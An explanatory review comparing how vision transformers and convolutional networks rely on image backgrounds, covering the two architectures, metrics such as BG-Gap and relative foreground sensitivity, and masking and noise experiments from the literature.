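# Background reliance in vision transformers and convolutional networks

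## How do the two kinds of network process an image?

An image classifier is a program that takes a photograph and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "cow" or "fire engine". Most modern classifiers are neural networks, which learn from labelled examples. The labelled object usually fills only part of the picture. Its pixels are the foreground, and the rest are the background. The network receives both, and ordinary training doesn't mark which pixels the label refers to.

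Suppose that most cows in the training photographs stand on grass. Grass then predicts "cow" almost as well as horns and hide do. Relying on it helps on ordinary test images, which come from the same sort of photographs, because the grass can lead a network to the right answer when the cow is small, blurred or half behind a fence. But it can cause an error when the cow is on a beach, because sand and surf count as evidence for other classes. *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Spurious Correlations?* (Ghosal, Ming and Li, 2022) gives a similar example with birds. Most waterbirds in its training images appear over water, and a network that relies on the water fails on a waterbird over land. A cue that holds for most training examples but isn't part of what makes the label correct is usually called a spurious correlation.

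Two designs dominate image classification: convolutional networks, which became the standard after 2012, and vision transformers, which joined them in 2020 and use an operation called attention. Researchers have since disputed whether vision transformers rely on backgrounds more or less than convolutional networks do. The dispute starts from how each design combines information across an image.

### Convolution

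An image enters the network as a grid of pixels with three numbers each, for red, green and blue. A convolutional layer computes a new grid from the old one. At each position p, a 3×3 filter takes the nine values in and around p, multiplies each by a learned weight and adds up the results:

y(p) = Σ W(u) · x(p + u), where u runs over the nine offsets from (−1, −1) to (1, 1).

A filter applies the same nine weights at every position, so if it responds to a horn in the top left corner, it also responds to one in the bottom right. Each layer has many such filters. The weights are fixed after training, so the neighbour to the left gets the same weight whether it shows more of the cow or the start of the beach.

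The receptive field of a unit is the part of the image that can influence it. With 3×3 filters and stride 1, meaning that the filter moves one position at a time, a unit in the first layer has a receptive field 3 pixels wide. Each further layer combines neighbouring units from the layer before, which extends the field by one pixel on each side. After L layers, the field is a square 2L + 1 pixels wide, so it would take 112 layers to span a common input image 224 pixels wide.

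Practical networks need far fewer layers to span the image because they move their filters in larger steps. If neighbouring inputs to a layer lie j pixels apart in the original image, a filter of width k widens the receptive field by (k − 1)j. ResNet-50, a convolutional network with 50 layers, starts with a 7×7 filter of stride 2 and a 3×3 pooling step of stride 2, which together cover 11 pixels. Its next three 3×3 layers add 8 pixels each, for a total of 35. Later layers work on coarser grids and add up to 16, then up to 32 pixels each, and the field passes 224 pixels partway through the stage that works on a 14×14 grid. ResNet-50 then averages its last grid over all positions before it assigns a label, so the average includes the sand in the corners as well as the cow. A convolutional network can therefore use the background, although it combines distant regions only in its deeper layers.

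### Self-attention

Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, applied the transformer, a design from language processing, to images with as few changes as possible. Their Vision Transformer (ViT) cuts an image of H by W pixels into squares of P by P pixels, which gives N = HW/P² patches. A 224 × 224 image with 16 × 16 patches therefore has 14 × 14 = 196 patches. Each patch holds 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 numbers, which a learned linear map turns into one vector, called a token. ViT also adds a class token, which corresponds to no patch, and computes its output from that token after the last layer.

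The transformer's layers do not use the order of their inputs. ViT therefore adds a position embedding to each token, a learned vector for the token's place in the sequence. These embeddings carry no information about the two-dimensional layout at the start of training, so the network has to learn from data which patches are neighbours.

Self-attention then mixes the tokens in four steps:

1. Three learned matrices turn every token into a query, a key and a value, each a vector of length d.
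2. For a given token i, the layer takes the inner product of its query with the key of every token j and divides by √d. The result is a score for each j.
3. The softmax function exponentiates the scores and divides by their sum, which gives positive weights that add up to 1. Scores of 2, 1 and 0, for example, become weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.
4. The output for token i is the sum of all values, each multiplied by its weight.

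With the queries, keys and values stacked as the rows of matrices Q, K and V, the whole operation is

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V.

Each layer runs several of these attention operations, called heads, in parallel and joins their outputs. The base-size ViT has 12 layers, each with 12 heads (d = 64). Between attention steps, a small network processes each token separately, and shortcut connections carry each token's previous content forward.

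Attention differs from convolution in two ways that matter for background reliance. First, every token can draw on all the others in the first layer, so a patch of hide can take in information from the sand at the far edge before the network has formed any representation of an animal. How much trained networks use this ability has to be measured, and attention heads differ widely. Second, attention computes its weights for each image from the content of the patches, whereas a convolutional filter applies the same weights to every image.

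### Six families of network

Most comparisons draw on six families of networks. He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) introduced ResNet, a stack of convolutional layers with shortcuts, in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*. Each shortcut adds the input x of a block of layers to the function F(x) that the block computes, so the block can pass x on unchanged when no change would be useful. This allowed them to train networks up to 152 layers deep on ImageNet. ResNet-50 is now the usual convolutional baseline.

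BiT is a scaled-up ResNet. In *Big Transfer (BiT)*, Kolesnikov, Beyer and colleagues (2019) widened the layers, changed how the network normalises its internal values, and pretrained it on more images. Pretraining is a first round of training on a large general collection, and fine-tuning is a second round on the task of interest. The letter in a BiT model's name indicates its pretraining data. BiT-S is pretrained on ImageNet-1k (1.28 million images in 1,000 classes) and BiT-M on ImageNet-21k (14.2 million images in about 21,000 classes), which some papers call ImageNet-22k. BiT-L is pretrained on JFT-300M, a Google collection of about 300 million images with noisy labels.

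When Dosovitskiy and colleagues pretrained ViT on ImageNet-1k alone, it performed worse than ResNets of similar size. They attributed this to its lack of built-in assumptions about images (inductive bias), and ViT came to be pretrained usually on the larger ImageNet-21k. Touvron, Cord and colleagues (2020) removed the need for the larger set in *Training data-efficient image transformers & distillation through attention*. Their DeiT-B has the same architecture as the base-size ViT but learns from ImageNet-1k only, using a different training recipe. Some versions of DeiT also learn to reproduce the outputs of a convolutional "teacher" network. Touvron and colleagues think these versions probably inherit some of the teacher's inductive bias, which would make them poor examples of a pure attention network.

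*Swin Transformer* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2021) introduced a design that restricts attention to local windows. Swin splits a 224-pixel image into patches of 4×4 pixels, which makes 56 × 56 = 3,136 tokens. Global attention would compare nearly ten million pairs of tokens in each head. Swin compares tokens only within windows of 7×7 patches, which cuts the number of pairs by a factor of 64. In the next layer the windows shift by three patches, so that information can cross the old borders. After each of the first three stages, the network merges blocks of 2×2 neighbouring tokens into one. Each side of a window therefore covers 28 pixels in the first stage, 56 in the second, 112 in the third and the full 224 in the last. Swin replaces ViT's position embeddings with a learned term, added to each attention score, that depends on the offset between the two patches.

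In *A ConvNet for the 2020s*, Liu, Mao and colleagues (2022) built ConvNeXt by modifying a ResNet-50 step by step to resemble Swin, without adding attention. Before changing the architecture, they retrained the ResNet-50 with a transformer-style recipe, which raised its ImageNet accuracy from 76.1% to 78.8%. They then redistributed its blocks across the stages, replaced the opening layers with one that processes the image in 4×4 patches, and enlarged the filters from 3×3 to 7×7, the same width as a Swin window. They also applied each of these filters to a single channel and adopted the transformer's activation and normalisation.

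### What changes between one network and another

A training recipe consists of the optimiser, the schedule, the regularisation and the image augmentation, which randomly changes the training images. Older recipes mostly crop and mirror the images. The recipes for DeiT, Swin and ConvNeXt add four stronger methods. RandAugment applies randomly chosen operations such as rotation or a change of contrast. Mixup blends two images and their labels. CutMix pastes a rectangle from one image into another and mixes the labels in proportion to area. Random erasing overwrites a rectangle of the image. At least two of these methods weaken the link between an object and its usual scene. CutMix, for example, regularly places part of a cow in an unrelated scene. A difference in background reliance between DeiT and an older ResNet could therefore come from the training recipe.

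| Network | How it combines positions | Usual pretraining data | Image augmentation | Parameters (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Convolution, mostly 3×3 | ImageNet-1k | Rescaling, crop, mirror, colour | 25.6 |
| BiT-S, BiT-M | Convolution, mostly 3×3 | ImageNet-1k (S), ImageNet-21k (M) | Crop, mirror | 25.5 (R50x1) to 936.5 (R152x4) |
| ViT | Global attention | ImageNet-21k | Original recipe: none of the four stronger methods | 86 (B/16), 305 (L/16) |
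| DeiT | Global attention | ImageNet-1k | All four, plus repeated copies of an image in a batch | 5 (Ti), 22 (S), 86 (B) |
| Swin | Attention in 7×7 windows | ImageNet-1k or ImageNet-21k | All four | 29 (T), 50 (S), 88 (B), 197 (L) |
| ConvNeXt | Convolution, 7×7 | ImageNet-1k or ImageNet-21k | All four | 29 (T), 50 (S), 89 (B), 198 (L), 350 (XL) |

In the BiT names, R50x1 means 50 layers of normal width and R152x4 means 152 layers of four times the normal width. In a ViT name, "/16" means that each patch is 16 by 16 pixels. The ViT entry for augmentation follows Touvron and colleagues, who list the original ImageNet-1k recipe for ViT-B alongside their own. Other ViT weights in use come from a later recipe, AugReg, which has stronger augmentation and regularisation, so the name "ViT" alone does not identify the recipe a study used.

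ViT-L/16 is often compared with ResNet-50. As the table shows, the transformer has about twelve times as many parameters and was trained on about eleven times as many images, with some twenty times as many classes. ViT was also trained with Adam, and ResNet with stochastic gradient descent. *Vision Transformers are Robust Learners* (Paul and Chen, 2021) lists ImageNet-1k accuracies of 85.15% for ViT-L/16 and 76% for its version of ResNet-50. If two such networks respond differently to a new background, attention is only one of at least five possible causes. Aware of this problem, Paul and Chen chose BiT-M as their main comparison for ViT because it shares the larger pretraining set. The two still differ in that ViT uses dropout, which switches off random units during training, and BiT does not.

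Swin and ConvNeXt come much closer to a matched comparison, in which two architectures share pretraining data and a training recipe and are close in size and accuracy. The smallest versions of both have about 29 million parameters and need the same amount of computation. Both train on ImageNet-1k for 300 passes with the same optimiser and the same four augmentation methods. Swin reaches 81.3% accuracy and ConvNeXt reaches 82.1%. Small differences remain, including batch size and learning rate.

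Attempts to match the two kinds of network for a fair comparison can go wrong. In *An Impartial Take to the CNN vs Transformer Robustness Contest*, Pinto, Torr and Dokania criticize earlier work for comparing transformers pretrained on ImageNet-21k with convolutional networks trained only on ImageNet-1k. They also object to studies that train both designs with the same recipe, since a transformer performs well below its best without its usual augmentation and long training schedule. They distrust parameter count as a measure of size because ViT-L/32 and ViT-L/16 have almost the same number of parameters, but ViT-L/16 needs about four times as much computation per image.

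### Two opposed predictions

Attention might make background reliance worse. Ghosal and colleagues observe that a transformer lacks the locality of convolution and may overfit more easily, so its all-to-all connections might strengthen spurious correlations in the training data. In the cow example, every token can use information about sand or grass anywhere in the picture from the first layer on. Because a transformer must learn even the layout of the image from data, little prevents it from using a scene cue that lowers the training error.

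The opposite prediction, that transformers rely less on the background, is based on their content-dependent weights. If the queries and keys come to distinguish animal from ground, the network can give the cow's patches large weights and the beach's patches small ones, wherever the cow stands. Pinto and colleagues report that a similar conjecture is common in the literature, namely that transformers learn more robust features because attention passes information across the whole image. They are sceptical because they think self-attention often gets the credit simply for being the most prominent difference between the two designs. In their view, a fair comparison is needed before crediting it.

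The formula is compatible with both predictions. This example assumes that the cow covers 49 of the 196 patches and ignores the class token. If all patches receive equal scores, the background gets 75% of the attention weight, in proportion to its area. If each cow patch scores 3 points higher than each background patch, the background's share falls to 3/(3 + e³), or about 13%. If each cow patch scores 1 point lower, the share rises to 89%. Training adjusts these scores to reduce the error on the training images, so a high score for grass can help if cows nearly always stand on grass in those images.

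The two arguments also depend on different properties of attention, and Swin can help separate the effects of these properties. It has content-dependent weights, but no global reach until its last stage. If global reach matters, Swin should behave more like ConvNeXt than like a ViT trained with the same data and recipe, whereas it should behave more like the ViT if the content-dependent weights matter.

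## How is reliance on the background measured?

Reliance on the background can mean either background ability or background dependence. Background ability is how often a network predicts the correct class from the background alone, which researchers test by removing the object. Background dependence is how much a network's predictions change when researchers replace or corrupt the background but keep the object the same.

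Two hypothetical networks sort photographs into nine classes, and each class has its own usual scene. Network A gives a class 6 points if its object is present and 2 points if its usual scene is present. Network B gives a class points only if its object and usual scene appear together. Both networks choose the class with the most points and guess when no class has any. Both are always right on ordinary photographs, where every object appears in its usual scene.

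If the object is hidden, Network A still gives 2 points to the right class and scores 100%, while Network B guesses at random and scores about 11%. If a cow then appears in the usual scene of another class, Network A gives "cow" 6 points and the other class 2, so its answer stays the same. Network B again guesses at random. Network A therefore has perfect background ability and no background dependence, while Network B has no ability beyond chance and depends on the background completely. A test with hidden objects would rank Network A as more reliant on backgrounds, although only Network B makes mistakes in new scenes.

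The two measures can also disagree for trained networks, though less sharply. Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, tested two convolutional networks trained on ImageNet. ResNet-50 classified 17.8% of images correctly from the background alone, compared with 11.9% for the smaller EfficientNet-B0. Yet when the background was changed to a random one, ResNet-50's accuracy fell by only 6.0 points, while EfficientNet-B0's fell by 11.9 points.

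### How ImageNet-9 separates objects from backgrounds

Xiao and colleagues built ImageNet-9 to vary objects and backgrounds independently. They grouped 370 ImageNet classes into nine broad ones: dog, bird, vehicle, reptile, carnivore, insect, instrument, primate and fish. They used broad classes because they needed images with a bounding box, a rectangle that marks where the object is, and ImageNet has too few such images to fill its narrow classes. They kept only images with exactly one box, which left 5,045 training and 450 test images per class.

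Xiao and colleagues made seven altered versions of the original images. A box drawn around an object always includes some background, so for the versions that need a closer outline they used GrabCut, an algorithm that automatically separates an object from its surroundings. They then checked the test images by hand and discarded cut-outs that had missed the object or kept much of the old background.

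| Version | Object | Background | Outline | Clues to the class that remain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Kept | Kept | None | Object and background |
| Only-BG-B | Black box | Kept | Bounding box | Background, size and shape of the box |
| Only-BG-T | Box filled with repeated strips of background | Kept | Bounding box | Background, traces of the box |
| No-FG | Black silhouette | Kept | GrabCut | Background, shape of the object |
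| Only-FG | Kept | Black | GrabCut | Object |
| Mixed-Same | Kept | From an image of the same class | GrabCut | Object and a fitting background |
| Mixed-Rand | Kept | From an image of a random class | GrabCut | Object, traces of its old background |
| Mixed-Next | Kept | From an image of the next class in a fixed order | GrabCut | Object, traces of its old background |

The background-only versions measure a network's ability to classify images from their backgrounds, but none of them contains only background. A network that Xiao and colleagues trained on Only-FG, where the background is always black, scored about 23% on background-only images, against 11% for guessing. They suspect that it could use the size of the removed box. *Are We Recognizing the Jaguar or Its Background?* (2026), a study of how networks tell individual jaguars apart, addresses this leak by using a generative model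 to fill the hole with plausible scenery. Xiao and colleagues had decided against this method because a generative model might fill a gap in a flower with an insect, restoring the class they had removed.

The nine broad classes also limit what the test can detect. A network trained on ImageNet-1k chooses among 1,000 labels, which researchers map to the nine classes. If a new background changes the answer from one breed of dog to another, the mapped answer is still "dog", and the test records no error.

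### BG-Gap

Xiao and colleagues measure dependence with the BG-Gap:

BG-Gap = accuracy on Mixed-Same − accuracy on Mixed-Rand.

A network that gets 82% of the Mixed-Same images right and 76% of the Mixed-Rand images right has a BG-Gap of 6 percentage points. *Two-stage Vision Transformers and Hard Masking offer Robust Object Representations* (2025) still uses the same definition.

The measure compares accuracy on the two mixed versions, rather than on Mixed-Rand and the original photographs, because pasting leaves rough edges and sometimes a rim of the old background. These flaws may cause errors whatever the new scene shows. Both mixed versions contain them, so subtracting one accuracy from the other largely removes their effect.

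The choice of baseline can change a comparison. *LeVLJEPA* (2026) compares several ways of pretraining the same ViT-B/16 on images with captions, and reports how far accuracy falls from the original photographs. On Mixed-Rand, accuracy falls by 17.21 points for the LeVLJEPA network and 18.09 for a network pretrained with an older method, SigLIP. On Mixed-Same, where the scene still fits the class, it falls by 5.95 and 7.03 points. The BG-Gap is the difference between the two drops, which is 11.26 points for LeVLJEPA and 11.06 for SigLIP. LeVLJEPA's advantage of almost a point on Mixed-Rand disappears when Mixed-Same is the baseline, which suggests that the advantage came from a better tolerance of pasted images in general.

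BG-Gap is a difference between two averages, so opposite changes cancel out. Suppose a network gets 80 of 100 objects right on Mixed-Same and 75 right on Mixed-Rand. The BG-Gap is 5 points whether 5 objects went from right to wrong and the rest stayed the same, or 15 went from right to wrong and 10 went from wrong to right. The background affected five times as many answers in the second case.

The size of the gap also depends on which objects are paired with which backgrounds. Li (2026), in *A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images*, pasted eight kinds of object onto eight kinds of background, matching each kind of object with a different kind of background. Using the same cut-outs and backgrounds throughout, mean accuracy over 14 classifiers was 50.3% with random pairing, 57.7% with the easiest pairing and 43.7% with the hardest. Planes in front of buildings and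 trucks on the sea reduced accuracy the most. Li used only classifiers whose accuracy barely changed when each object was pasted back onto its own surroundings, so flaws in the pasting are unlikely to explain the differences. A BG-Gap therefore depends on the backgrounds in the test set as well as the network, and gaps from different test sets aren't directly comparable.

An average over classes can mislead too. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) tested several versions of CLIP, a family of networks trained on images and captions, on 33,000 images with varied backgrounds. Classes that lost a lot of accuracy with one version mostly did so with the others, and the paper attributes the effect mainly to the dataset and the class. If so, two studies with different classes could report different gaps for the same network.

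BG-Gap also does not distinguish between a background that misleads a network and one that only disrupts recognition. A network that labels a cow on a beach "ship" has probably relied on the sea, while one that labels it "piano" may just have failed on an odd image. *DECAF* (You, 2026) audits 72 networks on ImageNet-9 and separates these cases by recording whether the answer switches to the class that the new background came from.

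### Relative foreground sensitivity

Replacing an image's background brings in evidence for another class, whereas random noise damages the existing evidence without adding a recognisable scene. In *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity*, Moayeri, Pope and colleagues (2022) built a measure using noise. They made RIVAL10, a set of about 26,000 ImageNet images in ten classes, and paid workers to outline the object in each one. They then made two kinds of noisy copy by adding random values either to the object's pixels or to all other pixels. They used seven noise levels, with ten random draws per image and region at each level.

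Let a_fg be a network's accuracy with noise on the foreground, a_bg its accuracy with noise on the background, and a the mean of the two. Relative foreground sensitivity is

RFS = (a_bg − a_fg) / (2 min(a, 1 − a)).

The score is positive when noise on the object does more harm than noise on the background. It runs from −1 to 1. The denominator means that the same difference in accuracy can give quite different scores:

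- With a_bg = 0.90 and a_fg = 0.80, the mean is 0.85 and the smaller of 0.85 and 0.15 is 0.15. RFS is 0.10 / 0.30, or about 0.33.
- With a_bg = 0.55 and a_fg = 0.45, the mean is 0.50. RFS is 0.10 / 1.00, or 0.10.

The denominator is the largest difference that two accuracies with that mean could have. Accuracies with a mean of 0.85 can differ by at most 0.30 (1.00 and 0.70), because neither can exceed 1, while accuracies with a mean of 0.50 can differ by 1.00. RFS is therefore the observed difference as a fraction of the largest possible difference. Moayeri and colleagues wanted this correction because a network that withstands noise well loses little accuracy when either region is corrupted, so its raw difference would be small regardless of how it used the background.

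The correction assumes that accuracy can range from 0 to 1. With ten equally common classes, however, a network that only guesses scores about 0.10. If noise on the object reduces a network to guessing and noise on the background leaves its accuracy at 0.20, RFS is 0.10 / 0.30, or 0.33. But if accuracy can't fall below 0.10, this is the largest possible gap between two accuracies with a mean of 0.15. The upper limit is usually the network's accuracy on clean images, which is somewhat below 1.

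It also assumes that a small difference near the limit means as much as a large one in the middle. Accuracies of 0.99 and 0.98 again give an RFS of 0.33, although they differ by one percentage point instead of ten. On the RIVAL10 test set of about 5,300 images, one point is about 53 images, so small measurement errors matter most for the networks that noise hardly affects.

RFS compares the effects of foreground and background noise but doesn't measure how large those effects are. A network with an accuracy of 0.95 under each kind of noise has an RFS of 0, and so does one with an accuracy of 0.50 under each, though background noise has harmed the second far more. A high RFS therefore doesn't mean that a network ignores the background.

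Equal noise per pixel also adds more total noise to the larger region. Moayeri and colleagues therefore repeated the test with the same total noise (measured by its L2 norm) in each region, and found nearly the same trends. They also calculated the measure for single images by replacing the two accuracies with the probabilities that the network gives to the true class.

### Worst-group accuracy

BG-Gap and RFS are usually averages over all classes. Where a test set labels the background as well as the object, researchers can look at each combination of the two. A group is one such combination, such as waterbirds over land, and worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy in any group:

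worst-group accuracy = min over all groups g of (correct answers in g / images in g).

Ghosal and colleagues measure worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy on whichever group of images a network handles worst. They pair two kinds of bird with two kinds of background, which makes four groups. In a hypothetical test of 1,000 images, 900 show a bird against its usual background and 100 show a bird against the other one. If a network gets 98% of the first set right and 60% of the second, its average accuracy is 94.2%. Its worst-group accuracy is at most 60%, which would be hard to tell from the average alone.

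A low score may have a cause other than the background. Waterbirds over land may be hard to classify because land misleads the network, or because waterbirds are hard to recognise anywhere. Checking accuracy on waterbirds over water helps to tell these apart. Small groups also make the score noisier. In a group of 50 images, each image changes accuracy by two percentage points, and taking the minimum tends to select a group whose accuracy is low by chance. To compute the score, someone must also decide in advance which backgrounds matter.

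### Prediction consistency

The most direct test of dependence is to show a network the same object twice and compare its answers. Ghosal and colleagues put each of 11,788 cut-out birds on a water background and on a land background. Their consistency measure counts only pairs in which the network classifies the first image correctly, and gives the share of these in which the second image receives the same label:

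consistency = pairs with both images right / pairs with the first image right.

Because consistency tracks individual objects, changes in opposite directions no longer cancel. In the example of 100 objects above, the two networks had the same BG-Gap. With the Mixed-Same image taken first, the network that lost 5 correct answers and gained none has a consistency of 75/80, or 94%, while the one that lost 15 and gained 10 has a consistency of 65/80, or 81%.

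Consistency has to be read together with accuracy. A network that labels every picture "landbird" is right only on the landbirds, and its label for those never changes, so its consistency is 100%.

The measure also misses any change too small to alter the predicted label. If the probability of "cow" falls from 0.95 on grass to 0.55 on sand, and no other class overtakes it, the pair counts as consistent. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, avoid this by using the score itself. They treat a background as evidence for a class if removing it lowers that class's score by more than a set threshold, whether or not the label changes. You's measure combines the two approaches. It counts an image as background-reliant if the network is right on a same-class background, but a random-class background either changes the predicted label or lowers the probability of the true class by at least 0.20.

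A score that hardly moves when the background changes doesn't prove that a network is independent of the background in general. In pairs where the change of background had shifted the score by less than 0.02, corrupting the backgrounds in other ways changed some of the answers. Paired tests establish how a network responds to the backgrounds the experimenter chose, and a different set might have more effect.

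### Why saliency maps are weaker evidence

A saliency map gives every pixel a number that estimates its influence on a network's output. Papers often overlay the map on the photograph as a heat map. A bright patch on the background suggests that the network used the background, but doesn't prove it. Xiao and colleagues show maps for two images in which a network trained on random backgrounds has more bright pixels on the object than a network trained on ordinary images. This is consistent with the two networks' accuracies, but two images are too few to show how reliable saliency maps are.

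Moayeri and colleagues had an outline of every object in RIVAL10, so they could compare saliency maps with the objects on a large scale. They made the maps with Grad-CAM, a common method that computes them from a network's gradients. They kept the pixels with a saliency of at least 0.5 and compared this region with the outlined object by intersection over union, which is the area the two share divided by the total area they cover. A score of 1 means the two regions coincide.

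Average overlap was similar across the models, although their RFS differed widely. Moayeri and colleagues also calculated four other measures of how well the maps fit the objects, and the five measures gave inconsistent rankings of the models. Adversarially trained ResNets, which learn from images altered to fool them, had the lowest RFS of any group. Yet their maps fitted the objects well, so a reader who saw only the maps would conclude that these networks concentrate on the object.

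One reason may be that a map shows a location but not what the network would do if the content there changed. According to You, saliency indicates where a response is localised, but establishing the response's role requires comparing paired images. Another may be that information moves inside a network. Wang and Lu report that the effect of a visual cue spreads beyond its original position in deeper layers. Grad-CAM usually works from a late layer, so a bright spot over the cow could partly reflect information from the grass.

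Saliency maps are also hard to compare between transformers and convolutional networks because the maps themselves vary with the architecture. Moayeri and colleagues describe the transformers' maps as patchy, while ResNets usually produce one or two compact clusters. *ForAug* (2025) divides the object's share of total saliency by its share of the image area, so a score of 1 means no preference for the object. Swin scored below 1 with Grad-CAM, which would suggest that it favours the background, but the paper attributes this to the way Grad-CAM is implemented for Swin. A difference between two architectures' maps may therefore reflect the mapping method, and needs support from a test that changes the image.

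| Measure | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the background alone | Whether a network can extract the class from the scene (ability) | Whether the scene affects the answer when the object is visible; how much came from the shape of the hole |
| BG-Gap | The net accuracy lost when a fitting background gives way to a random one, with most pasting flaws cancelled | Changes in opposite directions; whether the new scene misled the network or only disrupted it; the effect of other backgrounds |
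| RFS | Whether noise does more harm on the object or on the background, as a share of the largest possible difference | The total harm from background noise; the effect of a misleading scene; reliable differences when accuracy is close to 0 or 1 |
| Worst-group accuracy | Failures on a rare combination of class and background that an average hides | Whether the background or a difficult class caused the failure; the effect of backgrounds nobody labelled |
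| Consistency | How often a correct answer survives a change of background behind the same object | Shifts in the score that leave the label unchanged; whether the network is accurate overall |
| Overlap of saliency map and object | Where a mapping method locates influence, and which images deserve a closer look | How much the answer would change with another background; a fair ranking of different architectures |

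## What happens when the object or the background is hidden?

Hiding part of a photograph is the most direct way to test whether a network relies on that part. In most of the main experiments, which date from 2021 to 2024, transformers performed better than convolutional networks whether the object or the background was hidden. But researchers have to fill the hidden region with something, usually black, grey or noise, and a network processes the filling like any other part of the picture. A convolutional network might therefore do badly because it needed the hidden region, or because large black squares interfere with how it processes the rest of the picture.

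### Masking by bounding box

Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues (2022), in *What Do Vision Transformers Learn?*, generated images that strongly activate a chosen unit in a network. The images from ViTs had better backgrounds than those from convolutional networks. One unit in layer 6 of ViT-B/16 appeared to respond to grass together with snow. In a photograph of a wolf, it was active on the ground and inactive on every patch that contained part of the animal.

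To measure how much such information helps, they took ImageNet-1k training images that come with bounding boxes and made two copies of each, one with only the inside of the box and one with only the outside. They recorded top-5 accuracy, which counts an answer as right if the true class is among the network's five highest-scoring classes, and top-1 accuracy, which requires the true class to come first. In the table, the scores for masked images are percentages of each network's accuracy on whole images.

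| Network | Whole image, top-5 | Object only, top-5 | Background only, top-5 | Whole image, top-1 | Object only, top-1 | Background only, top-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 98.44 | 93.91 | 28.10 | 89.25 | 91.53 | 15.04 |
| ViT-B/16 | 99.22 | 95.64 | 31.59 | 92.37 | 93.70 | 16.98 |
| ViT-L/32 | 99.32 | 93.89 | 31.07 | 94.64 | 90.63 | 17.67 |
| ViT-L/16 | 99.57 | 96.18 | 33.69 | 95.00 | 93.88 | 19.08 |
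| ResNet-50 | 98.00 | 89.69 | 18.69 | 87.67 | 85.59 | 9.25 |
| ResNet-152 | 98.85 | 90.74 | 19.68 | 82.92 | 82.03 | 8.24 |
| DenseNet121 | 96.55 | 89.58 | 17.53 | 90.58 | 86.53 | 9.72 |
| MobileNetv2 | 96.09 | 86.84 | 15.94 | 83.77 | 85.58 | 8.75 |

Without the background, ViT-B/16 lost 4.4% of its top-5 accuracy and ResNet-50 lost 10.3%. Without the object, ViT-B/16 kept 31.59% of its top-5 accuracy and ResNet-50 kept 18.69%. Their top-5 accuracy across all images was then about 31% and 18%, compared with 0.5% for guessing. The ViT was therefore better at using the background but depended on it less.

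These results are compatible if the ViT, like the hypothetical Network A, treats object and scene as separate cues and can classify an image from either one. A network with fewer cues, or with cues that work only together, loses more when either the object or the background is hidden. Alternatively, ViTs may simply tolerate black rectangles better, wherever they are, which would raise both scores even if the networks use backgrounds in the same way.

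Higher accuracy alone does not explain the difference. Within each family, networks with higher top-5 accuracy on whole images mostly score higher on backgrounds too. But ResNet-152, which is slightly more accurate than ViT-B/32 on whole images, keeps only 19.68% of its accuracy on backgrounds, compared with 28.10% for ViT-B/32.

### Other possible causes of the difference

A rectangle rarely fits an object closely. A round object that touches all four sides of a square box fills π/4 of the box, or 79%, and the other 21% is background. Ghiasi and colleagues point out that a box around the wolf would include some of the grass and snow at its feet. They think ViTs may benefit more from this remaining background because they are better at using backgrounds. If so, ViTs seem less dependent on the background than they are, because they are still using the part left inside the box.

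The background-only images contain less of the object, since a box usually covers all of it, but they also contain clues to its class. The size and proportions of the box remain visible. Ghiasi and colleagues also masked only objects of the labelled class, so other objects stayed in the picture as background. For example, an image labelled "saddle" could still show most of the horse.

Some of the background scores may also come from memory of particular pictures, because the test images were taken from the training set. ViT-B/16 had fitted these images more closely than new photographs, with a top-1 accuracy of 92.37% on them and 84.20% on the ImageNet validation set. A network that has memorised a photograph of a cow in front of a red barn can classify it as "cow" from the barn alone, even though barns don't predict cows in general. Measuring the size of this effect would require images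 from outside the training set.

Of three convolutional networks tested on whole images, DenseNet121 has the highest top-1 accuracy, followed by ResNet-50 and then ResNet-152. Their top-5 order is the reverse, so some rows may be mislabeled. This would not change the comparison between families, because all four convolutional networks score between 8% and 10% on backgrounds alone and all four ViTs score between 15% and 20%.

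Pretraining is the most serious difference. Ghiasi and colleagues took their ViTs from a public collection, where the names of the base-size weights end in "imagenet1k". This probably refers to fine-tuning on ImageNet-1k after pretraining on ImageNet-21k. ViT-B/16 is unlikely to have learned from ImageNet-1k alone, because its accuracy was 84.20%, and Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that ViTs pretrained only on that set did worse than ResNets of similar size. The convolutional networks came from PyTorch's library, whose ResNets were trained only on ImageNet-1k.

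If this is right, the ViTs learned from a much larger dataset that labels some things usually found in the background of ImageNet-1k photographs, such as many kinds of tree. Such training could improve any architecture's ability to use background information. DeiT would have been a useful check because it uses ViT's architecture without the larger dataset. Ghiasi and colleagues used DeiT elsewhere in their study but left it out of the masking test.

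### Noise on the object or the background

Moayeri and colleagues included DeiT and used RIVAL10's object outlines, which avoid the errors of marking an object with a rectangle. They kept each pretrained network fixed and trained a new linear layer on its final features to choose among the ten classes. They ran roughly 350,000 trials per network across all test images, noise levels and random draws. The standard deviation of the noise ran from 12% to 82% of the full range of pixel values.

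The networks had similar accuracy on clean images. ResNet-50 reached 99.10%, the small ViT 98.96% and the small DeiT 99.30%. All three have between 22 and 24 million parameters, and the trends were the same when Moayeri and colleagues compared only networks of about this size. However, RIVAL10 consists of ImageNet-1k images, so its test set partly overlaps with the images used in pretraining.

At low noise, transformers sometimes had a lower RFS than ResNets, so background noise did relatively more damage to them. As the noise increased, RFS rose in transformers and stayed roughly flat in ResNets. Moayeri and colleagues suggest that transformers adjust their attention to each region according to how corrupted it is. The low-noise results deserve less weight because transformers lose little accuracy at low noise, and the RFS formula magnifies small differences when the losses are small.

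The suggestion about attention needs another assumption to explain the rise in RFS. A network that shifts its attention away from noise would favour the object when the background is noisy, which raises RFS, but it would also favour the background when the object is noisy, which lowers RFS. RFS goes up overall only if the first shift helps more, perhaps because a clean object is better evidence than a clean background. Moayeri and colleagues measured accuracy, not attention weights, so their experiment can't confirm that these shifts happened.

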